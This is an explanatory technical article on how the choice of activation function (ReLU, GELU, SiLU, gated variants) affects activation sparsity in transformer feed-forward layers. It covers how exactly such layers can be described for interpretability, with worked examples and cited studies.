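# Activation functions, activation sparsity and how well a feed-forward layer can be described

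## What does a feed-forward layer compute, and what counts as a description of it?

A feed-forward layer is one of the two main parts of a transformer block, the unit that a large language model repeats dozens of times. The other part, attention, carries information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It takes the vector of numbers that represents a token (a word or a piece of a word) in its context, passes it through one wide hidden layer of neurons, and adds the result back to the vector.

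An activation function is a simple curve applied to each neuron separately, and it determines how much the neuron contributes. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues recount in *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) that the original transformer used ReLU, which returns exactly zero for every negative input. Many later models moved to smoother functions, chiefly GELU and SiLU, whose output is almost never exactly zero. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A description of what the layer did on a token can omit a neuron whose output is exactly zero without any error, but omitting one whose output is −0.1 introduces some error.

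### The layer as a sum over neurons

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the plain layer as two matrix multiplications with an activation function f in between:

FF(x) = f(xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the base model that Shazeer used, x has 768 entries and the hidden layer has 3,072 neurons. Regrouping the same equation by neuron gives a more useful form:

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b₂, with aᵢ = f(kᵢ·x + bᵢ)

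Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and the weighted sum kᵢ·x + bᵢ is its pre-activation. The activation aᵢ is a single number that multiplies the neuron's output vector vᵢ. Training fixes the output vectors, so a new input changes only the activations that multiply them. On this basis, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the layer as a kind of lookup, in which the input matches each key kᵢ more or less well and the layer retrieves the value vᵢ in proportion to aᵢ. On any token, the neurons with aᵢ = 0 add nothing to the output, and the rest form the active set.

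A gated layer has a second set of input weights. Leaving out the bias terms, as Shazeer does, it computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

The factor f(gᵢ·x), called the gate, multiplies a linear projection uᵢ·x. Shazeer's names for the variants combine the activation function with GLU, for gated linear unit. ReGLU has a ReLU gate, GEGLU a GELU gate and SwiGLU a SiLU gate. Like a plain ReLU neuron, a ReGLU neuron has zero activation whenever gᵢ·x is negative. But when gᵢ·x is positive, its activation is the product of two linear functions of the input, so it can be negative, and it grows with the square of the input's size.

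The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, to keep the total constant. Both layers have about 4.7 million weights, but each gated neuron has 2,304 and each plain one has 1,536. This difference matters when we measure a description by counting neurons.

SwiGLU is now the standard choice in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). These models differ from the first transformers in two ways, smoothness and gating, so comparing old and new models directly cannot separate the two effects. Researchers can also impose sparsity themselves. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) include a variant that keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. This works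 with any activation function, but the zeros come from the researcher's intervention rather than from the model's own computation, as they do with ReLU.

### ReLU, GELU and SiLU as one family

The three functions look like separate inventions, but one formula covers them all, two exactly and GELU approximately:

f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function xσ(βx) multiplies the pre-activation x by a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 as βx increases, and β sets how abruptly it rises. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found this function by automated search in *Searching for Activation Functions* and named it Swish. It is the straight line x/2 at β = 0 and SiLU at β = 1. As β goes to infinity, the sigmoid approaches 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the function becomes ReLU.

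GELU falls in between. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. They derived it as the average output of a neuron that passes on its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero. They also give the approximation x·σ(1.702x), which puts GELU at β ≈ 1.7. The fit is close but not exact. At x = −1, the function with β = 1.7 returns −0.154, while GELU returns −0.159.

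| Pre-activation | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

ReLU, SiLU and GELU give nearly the same output for positive inputs. For negative inputs, ReLU outputs zero, while SiLU and GELU dip below zero and then climb back towards it as the input becomes more negative. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.3, and GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75. In SiLU and GELU, a mildly negative pre-activation therefore has more effect than a strongly negative one.

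Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is exactly zero. It is close to zero by definition for GELU and SiLU, because these functions return exactly zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero (rounding aside). To measure sparsity in a layer that uses either function, researchers have to choose a small threshold and count the neurons whose activations fall below it in magnitude. The result depends on the threshold they choose. With a threshold of 0.01, a neuron with a pre-activation of −3 counts as inactive under GELU and active under SiLU.

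The distinction between smooth and hard activation functions is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Since x·σ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β, multiplying every neuron's input weights and bias by 8 and dividing its output vector by 8 turns a plain layer with β = 8 into a SiLU layer that computes the same function. A SiLU layer with large input weights therefore behaves almost like a ReLU layer, except that its activations can't be exactly zero over a whole range of inputs.

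Squared ReLU squares ReLU's output, so an input of 3 gives 9. It keeps ReLU's hard cut-off, with negative inputs still giving 0. A layer that uses it computes the same function as a ReGLU layer whose two sets of input weights are identical. *Primer* (2021) brought squared ReLU into the transformer's feed-forward layer, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it in a recent language model.

### Three kinds of description

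In one sense the weights describe the layer completely, but they are 4.7 million numbers that nobody can read. A more useful description has to be shorter or easier to understand, and preferably still true. People who write about "describing" a layer mean at least three different things.

One kind of description is an exact formula that holds near a single input. Once we know which neurons in a ReLU layer are on, we can reduce the layer to a linear formula that holds until some neuron switches. We can measure the formula's length by the number of active neurons, the number of weights attached to them, or the number of bits needed to specify which neurons are active. If 150 of the 3,072 neurons fire, their input and output weights come to 230,400 numbers. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, represent the on/off pattern as a string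 of zeros and ones, with one digit per neuron, which takes 3,072 bits here. Because ones are rare in this string, a more efficient code needs only about 860 bits. If half of the neurons fired, such a code would save almost no bits.

The formula is perfectly faithful here by construction, so what remains to test is how wide a range of inputs it covers. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, require an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar interpretations. A smooth layer has no such exact simplification. One can leave out the neurons that contribute little and measure the error in the output vector, but the size of a neuron's contribution is its activation times the length of vᵢ, so a small activation does not guarantee a small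 effect. Thousands of small omitted contributions can also add up.

Another product is a single formula for the whole layer, good for all inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive polynomials that approximate a layer as closely as possible when its inputs follow a normal distribution. Length is then the number of coefficients, and it climbs steeply with the degree. For 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a linear formula has about 590,000 coefficients and a general quadratic one about 227 million, some 48 times as many as the layer has weights. So a quadratic is a simpler kind of function than the layer and a far longer one to write down, unless a few dominant terms do most of the work. Belrose and Rigg look for such terms by splitting the coefficients into their principal directions. For faithfulness they report the fraction of variance unexplained:

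FVU = E‖FF(x) − p(x)‖² / E‖FF(x) − E[FF(x)]‖²

where p is the polynomial and E is the average over inputs. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than always answering with the layer's average output. The value depends on which inputs go into the average, so a formula can score well on idealised inputs and worse on real text.

Most people picture a description of a neuron as a sentence about when it fires, such as "fires on legal citations". Ye and colleagues use a standard automated test of such sentences. A language model reads passages on which the neuron fired and writes a summary. It then predicts, from the summary alone, whether the neuron fires on passages it has not seen. A score of 1 means that every prediction is correct. Each description is about a sentence long, so the total length grows with the number of neurons that need one. The test measures whether a neuron fires, but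 not how strongly it fires or what its output vector does to the rest of the model. It also requires a definition of firing. Ye and colleagues count any activation above zero, which is natural for ReLU but rather odd for SwiGLU, where a slightly negative gate times a negative projection gives a positive product.

The length of an explanation can be measured in several ways. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that explanations can rank differently on the three. Of Shazeer's two layers, for example, the gated one is a third shorter when counted in neurons but no shorter when counted in parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rightly treat accuracy as a separate virtue, because an explanation can always be made shorter by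 making it less accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows this trade-off explicitly. It uses an understanding of a model's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the simplifications that shorten the proof also depart from what the model computes.

One measure of faithfulness looks past the layer to the model's behaviour, since an error in the layer's output may or may not matter further on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, select a small set of neurons, hold all the others at their average values, and compute

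faithfulness = (m(selected) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m is a score on some task. A value of 1 means that the selected neurons alone restore the full model's score. They then run the reverse check and hold the selected neurons at their averages instead; if the score falls to the level of "none", the selection has left out nothing important. Averages suit sparse layers badly, however. A ReLU neuron that fires on one token in a hundred has a small positive average, a value that it may never take on any actual token. Holding it at zero would be truer to its usual state.

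### Why single neurons, and why they disappoint

A layer's activations form a vector, which could in principle be described along any set of axes. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the neurons' axes are special. Between two purely linear steps, one can rotate the vector and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the output, so no set of axes is better than another. This is no longer true when an activation function is applied to each entry separately. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because the nonlinearity acts only along the neurons' axes, these axes are a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word "neuron" only for the entries immediately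 after the elementwise function. The same argument applies to gated layers, because their multiplication is also entry by entry.

A privileged basis makes it plausible that each neuron stands for one recognisable thing, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Black and colleagues show one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. A verbal description of a polysemantic neuron like these must either list every trigger, which makes it long, or name only one and be wrong about the others. The formula near an input is still exact, but each term no longer stands for one recognisable thing.

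The leading explanation for the polysemanticity observed in single neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that the layer as a whole stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in small networks that squeeze many features into few dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which recovers the feature perfectly. When the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and ReLU returns both features at half strength. The arrangement therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. Most features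 are absent from most real text, so the benefit of storing more features may outweigh the interference.

Superposition has led many researchers to stop using neurons as the unit of description. Black and colleagues propose using the regions of input space that share an on/off pattern instead. The most common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a very large dictionary. Its reconstruction is approximate, so part of the layer's activity stays unexplained. Arora and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both see an advantage in the original neurons because using them leaves no such unexplained part.

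### The hypothesis

An activation function with more silent neurons and a harder cut-off might allow shorter and more faithful descriptions, but this depends on the kind of description. The case is most straightforward for a formula that holds near one input, because each silent neuron is a term that can be deleted without losing accuracy. The benefit is less certain for descriptions in words, though a neuron that fires on few tokens has fewer activations to explain, and an exact zero makes clear what counts as firing. For a polynomial covering the whole layer, the effect may well be the opposite, because no polynomial can reproduce ReLU's sharp corner at zero.

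The three-arrow case also gives a reason to doubt that sentences can describe the neurons well. The overlapping features were recoverable there because the hard cut-off removed the interference completely, whereas GELU would have left −0.15 in place of each zero. A function that sets neurons to exactly zero may therefore make it easier for training to pack several meanings into each one. Few neurons would then be active, but those few would be hard to describe in words.

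## What can be said exactly about a layer near one input?

Near a single input, a linear formula describes a plain ReLU layer exactly. In practice, the formula's usefulness depends on how long it is and how similar another input must be for it to hold.

### From an active set to a matrix

Call the active set A. Without the silent neurons, the sum over neurons loses its activation function:

FF(x) = Σ_{i∈A} (kᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

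Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain x gives

FF(x) = Mx + c, where M = Σ_{i∈A} vᵢkᵢᵀ and c = Σ_{i∈A} bᵢvᵢ + b₂

The product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row r and column s is the r-th entry of vᵢ times the s-th entry of kᵢ. It has rank one, meaning that whatever input it multiplies, the result points along vᵢ. So M is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per active neuron. (Strictly speaking the map is affine, because of the constant c, but most papers call it linear.)

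A layer with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to check by hand.

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output vector | Pre-activation at x = (2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |

Neurons 1 and 3 fire. Their two rank-one matrices add up to M, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and c is (−1, −1). Then Mx + c = (2.5, 0.5), the same as 2 times the first output vector plus 0.5 times the third.

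The formula holds wherever the same neurons fire, which here means x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1. Each condition has a flat boundary, which is a line in this example and a hyperplane in general. The region is convex, so if two inputs share an active set, every input on the straight line between them shares it too.

The output doesn't jump at a boundary, because the neuron that switches there has a pre-activation of zero and contributes nothing. M gains or loses a single rank-one term. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar linear maps and therefore similar meanings. This is reasonable for a single layer with hundreds of active neurons, since the two maps differ by one term out of hundreds.

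### OpenBox and whole networks

The method that Chu and colleagues call OpenBox extends this to any network made only of piecewise linear layers. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the result compactly. For two hidden layers, the output before any final softmax is

η(x) = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀x + constant

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every silent one. One forward pass determines the D's, and multiplying the matrices together gives the formula. Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs sharing one on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. This is because, while the pattern stays fixed, every pre-activation in every layer is a linear function of the input, so each neuron's on/off condition is a linear inequality.

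OpenBox meets the exactness requirement by construction. LIME, a popular method, instead fits a simple model to perturbed copies of an input. In a comparison of the two on 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks, LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and differed badly on the task of telling coats from pullovers. Some of LIME's "probabilities" also fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

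The result for consistency is weaker. Chu and colleagues compared the formula for each image with the formula for its nearest neighbour, and the coefficients pointed in exactly the same direction for about half of the images. Two images in the same region always get the same formula, but OpenBox doesn't guarantee even similar formulas for similar images on opposite sides of a boundary.

Their image networks had only ten hidden neurons, and the training images fell into 78 regions for one task and 23 for the other. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with 160 hidden neurons on about 7,900 samples of credit data and found 7,423 regions. In 98% of these regions, there was only one training sample or all the samples belonged to one class. An exact description of this network needs nearly one formula per applicant. Sudjianto and colleagues propose merging the small regions into their neighbours,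 which makes the description shorter but no longer exact.

Exact regions are still useful for explaining a single decision. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) explain why a small control network chose an action by listing the non-redundant inequalities that define the region and the choice. To explain why the network did not choose another action, they move from region to region until they reach one where it would have chosen that action. They start from a single input because listing every region is generally infeasible, even for small networks.

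OpenBox does not apply to a whole transformer, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. In a language model with ReLU layers, the exact formula therefore covers one feed-forward layer at a time, from the layer's normalised input to the vector it adds to the residual stream.

### Gated ReLU layers are quadratic

Fixing the active set of a ReGLU layer removes the ReLU in the same way, but leaves a product of two linear functions:

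FF(x) = Σ_{i∈A} (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) vᵢ

Inside a region the layer is exactly quadratic. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, writes this out for a one-dimensional input with biases included. An active neuron with gate Gx + g, linear projection Ux + u and output weight D contributes

D(GUx² + (gU + Gu)x + gu)

The boundaries are still flat, and only the gates create them, because when uᵢ·x changes sign, the neuron's contribution passes smoothly through zero and the formula stays the same. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so doubling the input leaves the active set unchanged and multiplies the output by four.

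The pieces of a gated layer are more complicated than those of a plain ReLU layer, but a network may need fewer of them. Queiruga derives an error proportional to 1/n² for plain ReLU layers and 1/n³ for gated ones when n neurons approximate a smooth one-dimensional curve. In experiments with up to 50 neurons, the measured exponents were −2.13 and −3.08. The advantage of gating shrank with more input dimensions and disappeared on a dataset of Californian house prices with eight inputs. It is unknown whether gating has this advantage in a language model, which has thousands of dimensions.

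Belrose and Rigg discuss the limiting case in which the gate has no activation function. The layer is then quadratic everywhere, and there are no regions to track.

### How long is the exact formula?

Take a plain layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and 4,096 neurons. If a fraction p of the neurons fire, independently of each other, the shortest code for the active set needs on average

4,096 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

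We also need the weights of each active neuron, which are 1,024 input weights and 1,024 output weights (ignoring biases). Alternatively, we can add up the rank-one terms and write down M, which has about 1.05 million entries however many neurons are active.

| Activation sparsity | Active neurons | Bits to name them | Weights of the active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4.2 million |
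| 90% | 410 | about 1,920 | 840,000 |
| 99% | 41 | about 330 | 84,000 |

At 50% sparsity, M is a quarter as long as a list of the neurons that fire. The list becomes shorter only when fewer than 512 neurons fire, which means a sparsity above 87.5%. Moderate sparsity therefore doesn't shorten the description beyond what merging already does. The list also has the advantage that each entry is a part of the model that we can study on other inputs.

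Identifying the active neurons takes far fewer bits than specifying their weights. At 90% sparsity and 16 bits per number, the weights take about 13 million bits and the active set takes 1,920. A reader who already has the model's weights needs only the 1,920 bits.

If the description has to include the region where it is valid, it must also account for the silent neurons. In that region the active neurons stay on and the silent ones stay off, which gives one inequality per neuron. Stating the region can therefore take the input weights of all 4,096 neurons, about 4.2 million numbers. Some of the inequalities are redundant, and Chu and colleagues and Woods and colleagues both remove such inequalities. Woods and colleagues find them by solving one optimisation problem per inequality.

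Merging a gated layer's active neurons into one formula does not shorten the description, because a general quadratic formula has far more coefficients than the layer has weights. The only short exact description is a list of the active neurons, with 3,072 weights for each.

### How far does exactness reach?

The distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is the size of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of its input weight vector. In the three-neuron example the distances are 2, 0.5 and 0.35, so the formula is sure to hold within 0.35 of the input. With thousands of neurons, at least one pre-activation will almost always be very close to zero.

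We can roughly estimate the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. Suppose the 4,096 pre-activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each neuron's input weight vector has length 1. A given pre-activation has a probability of about 0.80t of lying within a small distance t of zero, so we expect about 4,096 × 0.80t neurons that close. This number reaches one at t ≈ 0.0003, which is also the average distance to the nearest boundary. The input vector would have a length of about 32, so changing it by one part in 100,000 can be enough to leave the region.

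Sparsity widens the region, but not by much. If we shift the pre-activations down until 90% of them are negative, the nearest boundary is on average 0.0007 away. At 99%, it is about 0.005 away. The distance depends on how many neurons are close to their threshold, and a layer with many inactive neurons can still have plenty that are nearly active.

These figures are illustrations, but measurements on small networks give similar values. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that in randomly initialised ReLU networks with n neurons, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by n. They also trained classifiers of handwritten digits and measured the distance at 10,000 random points. It stayed between roughly 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training. The idealised calculation for standard normal pre-activations gives 1.25/n.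 The scales of the inputs differ, so the close match is partly luck, but both distances scale as 1/n.

Very long training may enlarge the regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that Humayun and colleagues found a significant drop in the number of regions near the training data in the last phase of training, as the network becomes more robust to adversarial changes. But the regions would have to grow enormously before two different tokens typically shared one. In the standard normal case, even two inputs whose pre-activations have a correlation of 0.99 differ in the state of about 185 of the 4,096 neurons.

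In practice, the exact formula therefore applies to only one token in one context. It can still be a good approximation elsewhere, but there ReLU compares less favourably with smooth functions than one might expect.

### Smooth layers: never exact, but slow to fail

GELU and SiLU layers have no regions where they are exactly linear, so the best linear formula near an input uses the tangent to each neuron's activation curve. If a pre-activation moves from z to z + s, the tangent is wrong by about ½f″(z)s², where f″ is the curvature. The curvature at zero is β/2 for the family x·σ(βx), which gives 0.50 for SiLU, and about 0.80 for GELU. As β grows, the curvature at zero grows without limit and the function approaches ReLU, which bends only at zero.

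If a neuron's pre-activation starts at zero and moves by 0.1, the tangent is off by about 0.0025 with SiLU and 0.004 with GELU. With ReLU, if the pre-activation starts just above zero and moves down by 0.1, the tangent is off by almost 0.1, because it keeps sloping down while the neuron's output stays at zero. But the tangent is exact for most ReLU neurons, so we have to add up the errors across the whole layer.

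The earlier example had 4,096 standard normal pre-activations. Suppose each neuron also has an output vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, and every pre-activation moves up or down by 0.1. In the ReLU layer, about 160 neurons switch and the total error has a length of about 0.74. The error is about 0.17 for GELU and about 0.12 for SiLU. All three errors are small compared with the ReLU layer's output, which has a length of about 45. But the formula follows the change more closely for the two smooth layers, even though it is never exact for them and was exact for the ReLU layer at the starting point.

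This case is idealised, but the reason for the result is general. For small movements away from the input, the squared error grows with the third power of the movement in the ReLU layer and with the fourth power in the smooth ones. The ReLU formula is exact at the input itself and leaves out the inactive neurons. The smooth formula generally includes all 4,096 neurons, because the tangent has zero slope only at isolated points.

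Black and colleagues say that their arguments for the polytope view also apply to GELU, but this can be true only approximately, because a GELU layer has no flat-sided regions on which it is linear. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) creates such regions by replacing each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. The approximation has to be accurate only for the range of vectors the model produces on real text.

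Approximating GELU more accurately with straight pieces creates more boundaries. To stay within 0.001 of GELU with evenly spaced pieces, we need a breakpoint about every 0.1. Each neuron's input is then at most 0.05 from a breakpoint, and the nearest boundary in a layer of 4,096 neurons is on average about 0.00001 away, roughly 25 times closer than for ReLU. The formula is exact only for the approximation, and it holds on much smaller regions than for ReLU.

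### Leaving out the quiet neurons

The alternative for a smooth layer is to keep the strongly active neurons and drop the rest. The resulting error depends on where the dropped neurons' inputs fall on the activation function's curve. Suppose that 410 of 4,096 neurons have an activation of 1 and we drop the other 3,686, whose activations all have size a. If the output vectors have length 1 and independent directions, the squared lengths of the contributions add up on average. The kept part then has a length of about √410 ≈ 20, and the dropped part has a length of about a√3,686 ≈ 61a.

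| Pre-activation of the dropped neurons | Lost with ReLU | Lost with GELU | Lost with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | about 10 | about 16 |
| −3 | 0 | about 0.25 | about 8.6 |

The figures are illustrations, not measurements of any model. With SiLU at −1, the dropped neurons together carry about 39% of the output's squared length. At −3, dropping the quiet neurons works nearly as well with GELU as with ReLU, but still not with SiLU. The two smooth functions therefore behave quite differently, and how much of a layer's output is lost depends on how far below zero its quiet neurons usually lie.

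Two of the assumptions could be wrong in ways that raise or lower the loss. If the dropped output vectors tended to point the same way, the loss would be far larger than in the table, and if they cancelled each other it would be smaller. The dropped activations might also be nearly the same on every token, in which case one constant vector could replace most of them. A SwiGLU layer also multiplies the gate value by the linear projection uᵢ·x, so the product can be large even when the gate value is small. The loss in real models has to be measured.

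### The equivalent linear mapping of a language model

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives a linear formula for entire language models with smooth activation functions, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The formula uses one matrix per input token and reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million.

The method runs the model on a prompt and then treats some of the computed values as constants. In a SwiGLU layer it freezes the gates. Writing x* for the actual input, the layer becomes

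FF*(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ (uᵢ·x) vᵢ, with sᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x*)

Each sᵢ is now a fixed number, so the formula is linear in x, and at x = x* it agrees with the real layer. Golden also holds the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation step constant. Once every nonlinear factor is constant, the whole model is a chain of linear steps, and automatic differentiation can multiply them into one matrix per token.

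The remaining error comes from rounding. It was about one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers and one part in a million with 32-bit numbers. In the published version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), it is below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers.

However, the accuracy at x* is very little evidence of how the layer behaves, because a matrix can match any function at one nonzero input. If a function turns a nonzero x* into y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² does too, whatever the function does elsewhere. Golden's matrices contain more information about the model than this one because they come from its weights, but exact agreement at one point can't show that they describe the model well around it.

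A single gated neuron shows how a formula with a frozen gate can be exact at one input and wrong at others. Suppose the gate and the linear projection both receive the number x, so the neuron computes SiLU(x)·x. Freezing the gate at x* = −2 fixes its value at −0.238, and the formula −0.238x correctly gives 0.477 there. At x = −3 the formula rises to 0.715, but the true output falls to 0.427. At x = 1 the formula gives −0.238 instead of 0.731, so even the sign is wrong.

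The frozen formula leaves out the input's effect on the gate. In a plain ReLU layer, the gate is 0 or 1 and stays constant throughout the region, so the formula gives both the correct value and the correct slope. A smooth gate changes as the input changes. The ordinary derivative includes this change, but multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output. In a ReGLU layer without biases, for example, the product is exactly twice the output, because the output is quadratic in the input.

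Golden acknowledges this limit and calls the mapping "pointwise linear" to distinguish it from piecewise linear. The matrices can be extremely different a short distance from the input, so the method has to compute them again for every prompt. They are also large. Llama 3.2 3B uses vectors of 3,072 numbers, so reproducing one output vector for an eight-token prompt takes eight matrices with about 75 million entries in total. Golden finds that a few dominant directions account for most of each matrix, so a much shorter but approximate description would be possible.

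Those directions are the better reason to take the method seriously. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of them correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most". Golden also mixed the output of a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into the processing of unrelated prompts, and the models began to write about the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices evidently carry some information useful beyond their own prompt, though the paper presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models.

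Golden also argues that accuracy in a small neighbourhood matters less for language models, because their inputs are words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing between one word and the next. This is a fair point about the input embeddings, but it also means that replacing a single word changes the input so much that the old matrices no longer apply. Inside the model, the vector that reaches a feed-forward layer depends on the whole context and can take many nearby values, so the behaviour around a point does matter there.

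## How sparse are ReLU, GELU and SiLU layers, and why?

In trained language models, ReLU and squared ReLU typically leave between 80% and 97% of a layer's neurons at exactly zero on an average token. GELU and SiLU leave almost none at exactly zero, but many neurons in these layers contribute very little. In current models, one can often remove half or more of a layer's neurons on each token with little effect on the model's answers.

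### Counting zeros and counting small contributions

Counting exact zeros measures sparsity clearly for ReLU but is useless for smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) lists SiLU as "not sparse" in a Llama-style model with about 1.5 billion parameters. When the same kind of model switches to ReLU during fine-tuning, about 80% of its activations become zero. The zero count alone doesn't show whether the SiLU neurons were doing something important or had outputs close to zero.

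Counting activations below a small threshold is an imperfect way to measure sparsity, because a neuron with a small gate value can still make a large contribution. Typical activation sizes also differ between layers, so a threshold that suits one layer is too strict or too lenient in another.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, therefore measure the length of the whole vector that a neuron adds to the layer's output. In the notation for a gated layer, this is

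‖nᵢ(x)‖ = |f(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x)| ‖vᵢ‖

It includes the gate, the projection and the output vector, so it works for any activation function. A neuron counts as inactive if this length is below a threshold ε. To choose ε, Zhang and colleagues measure how much the inactive neurons contribute together. They call the result the cumulative error of tail truncation, or CETT:

CETT(x) = ‖Σ nᵢ(x) over the inactive neurons‖ / ‖FF(x)‖

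Suppose three neurons contribute (3, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0), and ε is 0.5. The last two are inactive because their lengths are below ε, and their sum, (0.3, 0.4), has length 0.5. The full output, (3.3, 0.4), has length 3.32, so the CETT is 0.5 / 3.32 = 0.15 and the thresholded sparsity is 67%. The formula adds the omitted vectors before taking the length, so contributions that cancel each other add nothing to the CETT.

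In practice, one sets a maximum acceptable CETT and searches, for each layer, for the highest threshold ε that keeps the CETT within that limit. Each layer then has its own threshold, but the relative error is about the same in all layers.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to LLaMA-2 7B, which has SwiGLU layers. A few neurons had large contributions and most had small ones, in similar proportions at every depth, although the average contribution grew from layer to layer. Dropping the 70% of neurons with the smallest contributions gave a CETT of about 0.2, which means the omitted part had about 4% of the output's squared length. This lowered the model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks by about 1%, while dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%.

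So a real SiLU-gated layer is far more compressible than the worst case in the idealised calculation, where dropping 90% of the neurons lost 39% of the squared length. But the 70% of neurons one can drop differ from token to token, and a description that leaves them out is approximate.

Thresholds also change the figures for ReLU. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of counting active neurons in a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters. Allowing a small error gave a share of active neurons 61% lower than counting every neuron above zero. At that ratio, an active share of 8% with the error allowed would correspond to about 20% under the exact count. Only the exact count applies to the linear or quadratic formula that holds without error near an input.

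### Natural sparsity in ReLU transformers

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, by Li, You and colleagues (2023), was the first broad study of how many neurons are silent. They trained T5, an encoder-decoder text model, and ViT, an image transformer, with plain ReLU layers in both models and no reward for sparsity during training.

About half of the activations in T5-Base were non-zero at the start of training, as expected from random weights. By the end, an average of 2.7% were non-zero, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers, and the figures were almost the same on text the model had not trained on. In ViT-B/16, 6.3% were non-zero at the end of training. In both models, the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones.

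A layer of T5-Base has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, so 2.7% is about 83 active neurons, which together have about 127,000 weights. The merged matrix M would have about 590,000 entries, so at this level of sparsity the list of active neurons is the shorter exact description.

The set of active neurons changes with the input, so the low average does not come from a fixed group that always fires while the rest never do. Li and colleagues checked this by running a pretrained T5 on about 410,000 tokens. In the first encoder layer, a few neurons fired about half of the time, and 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of the tokens.

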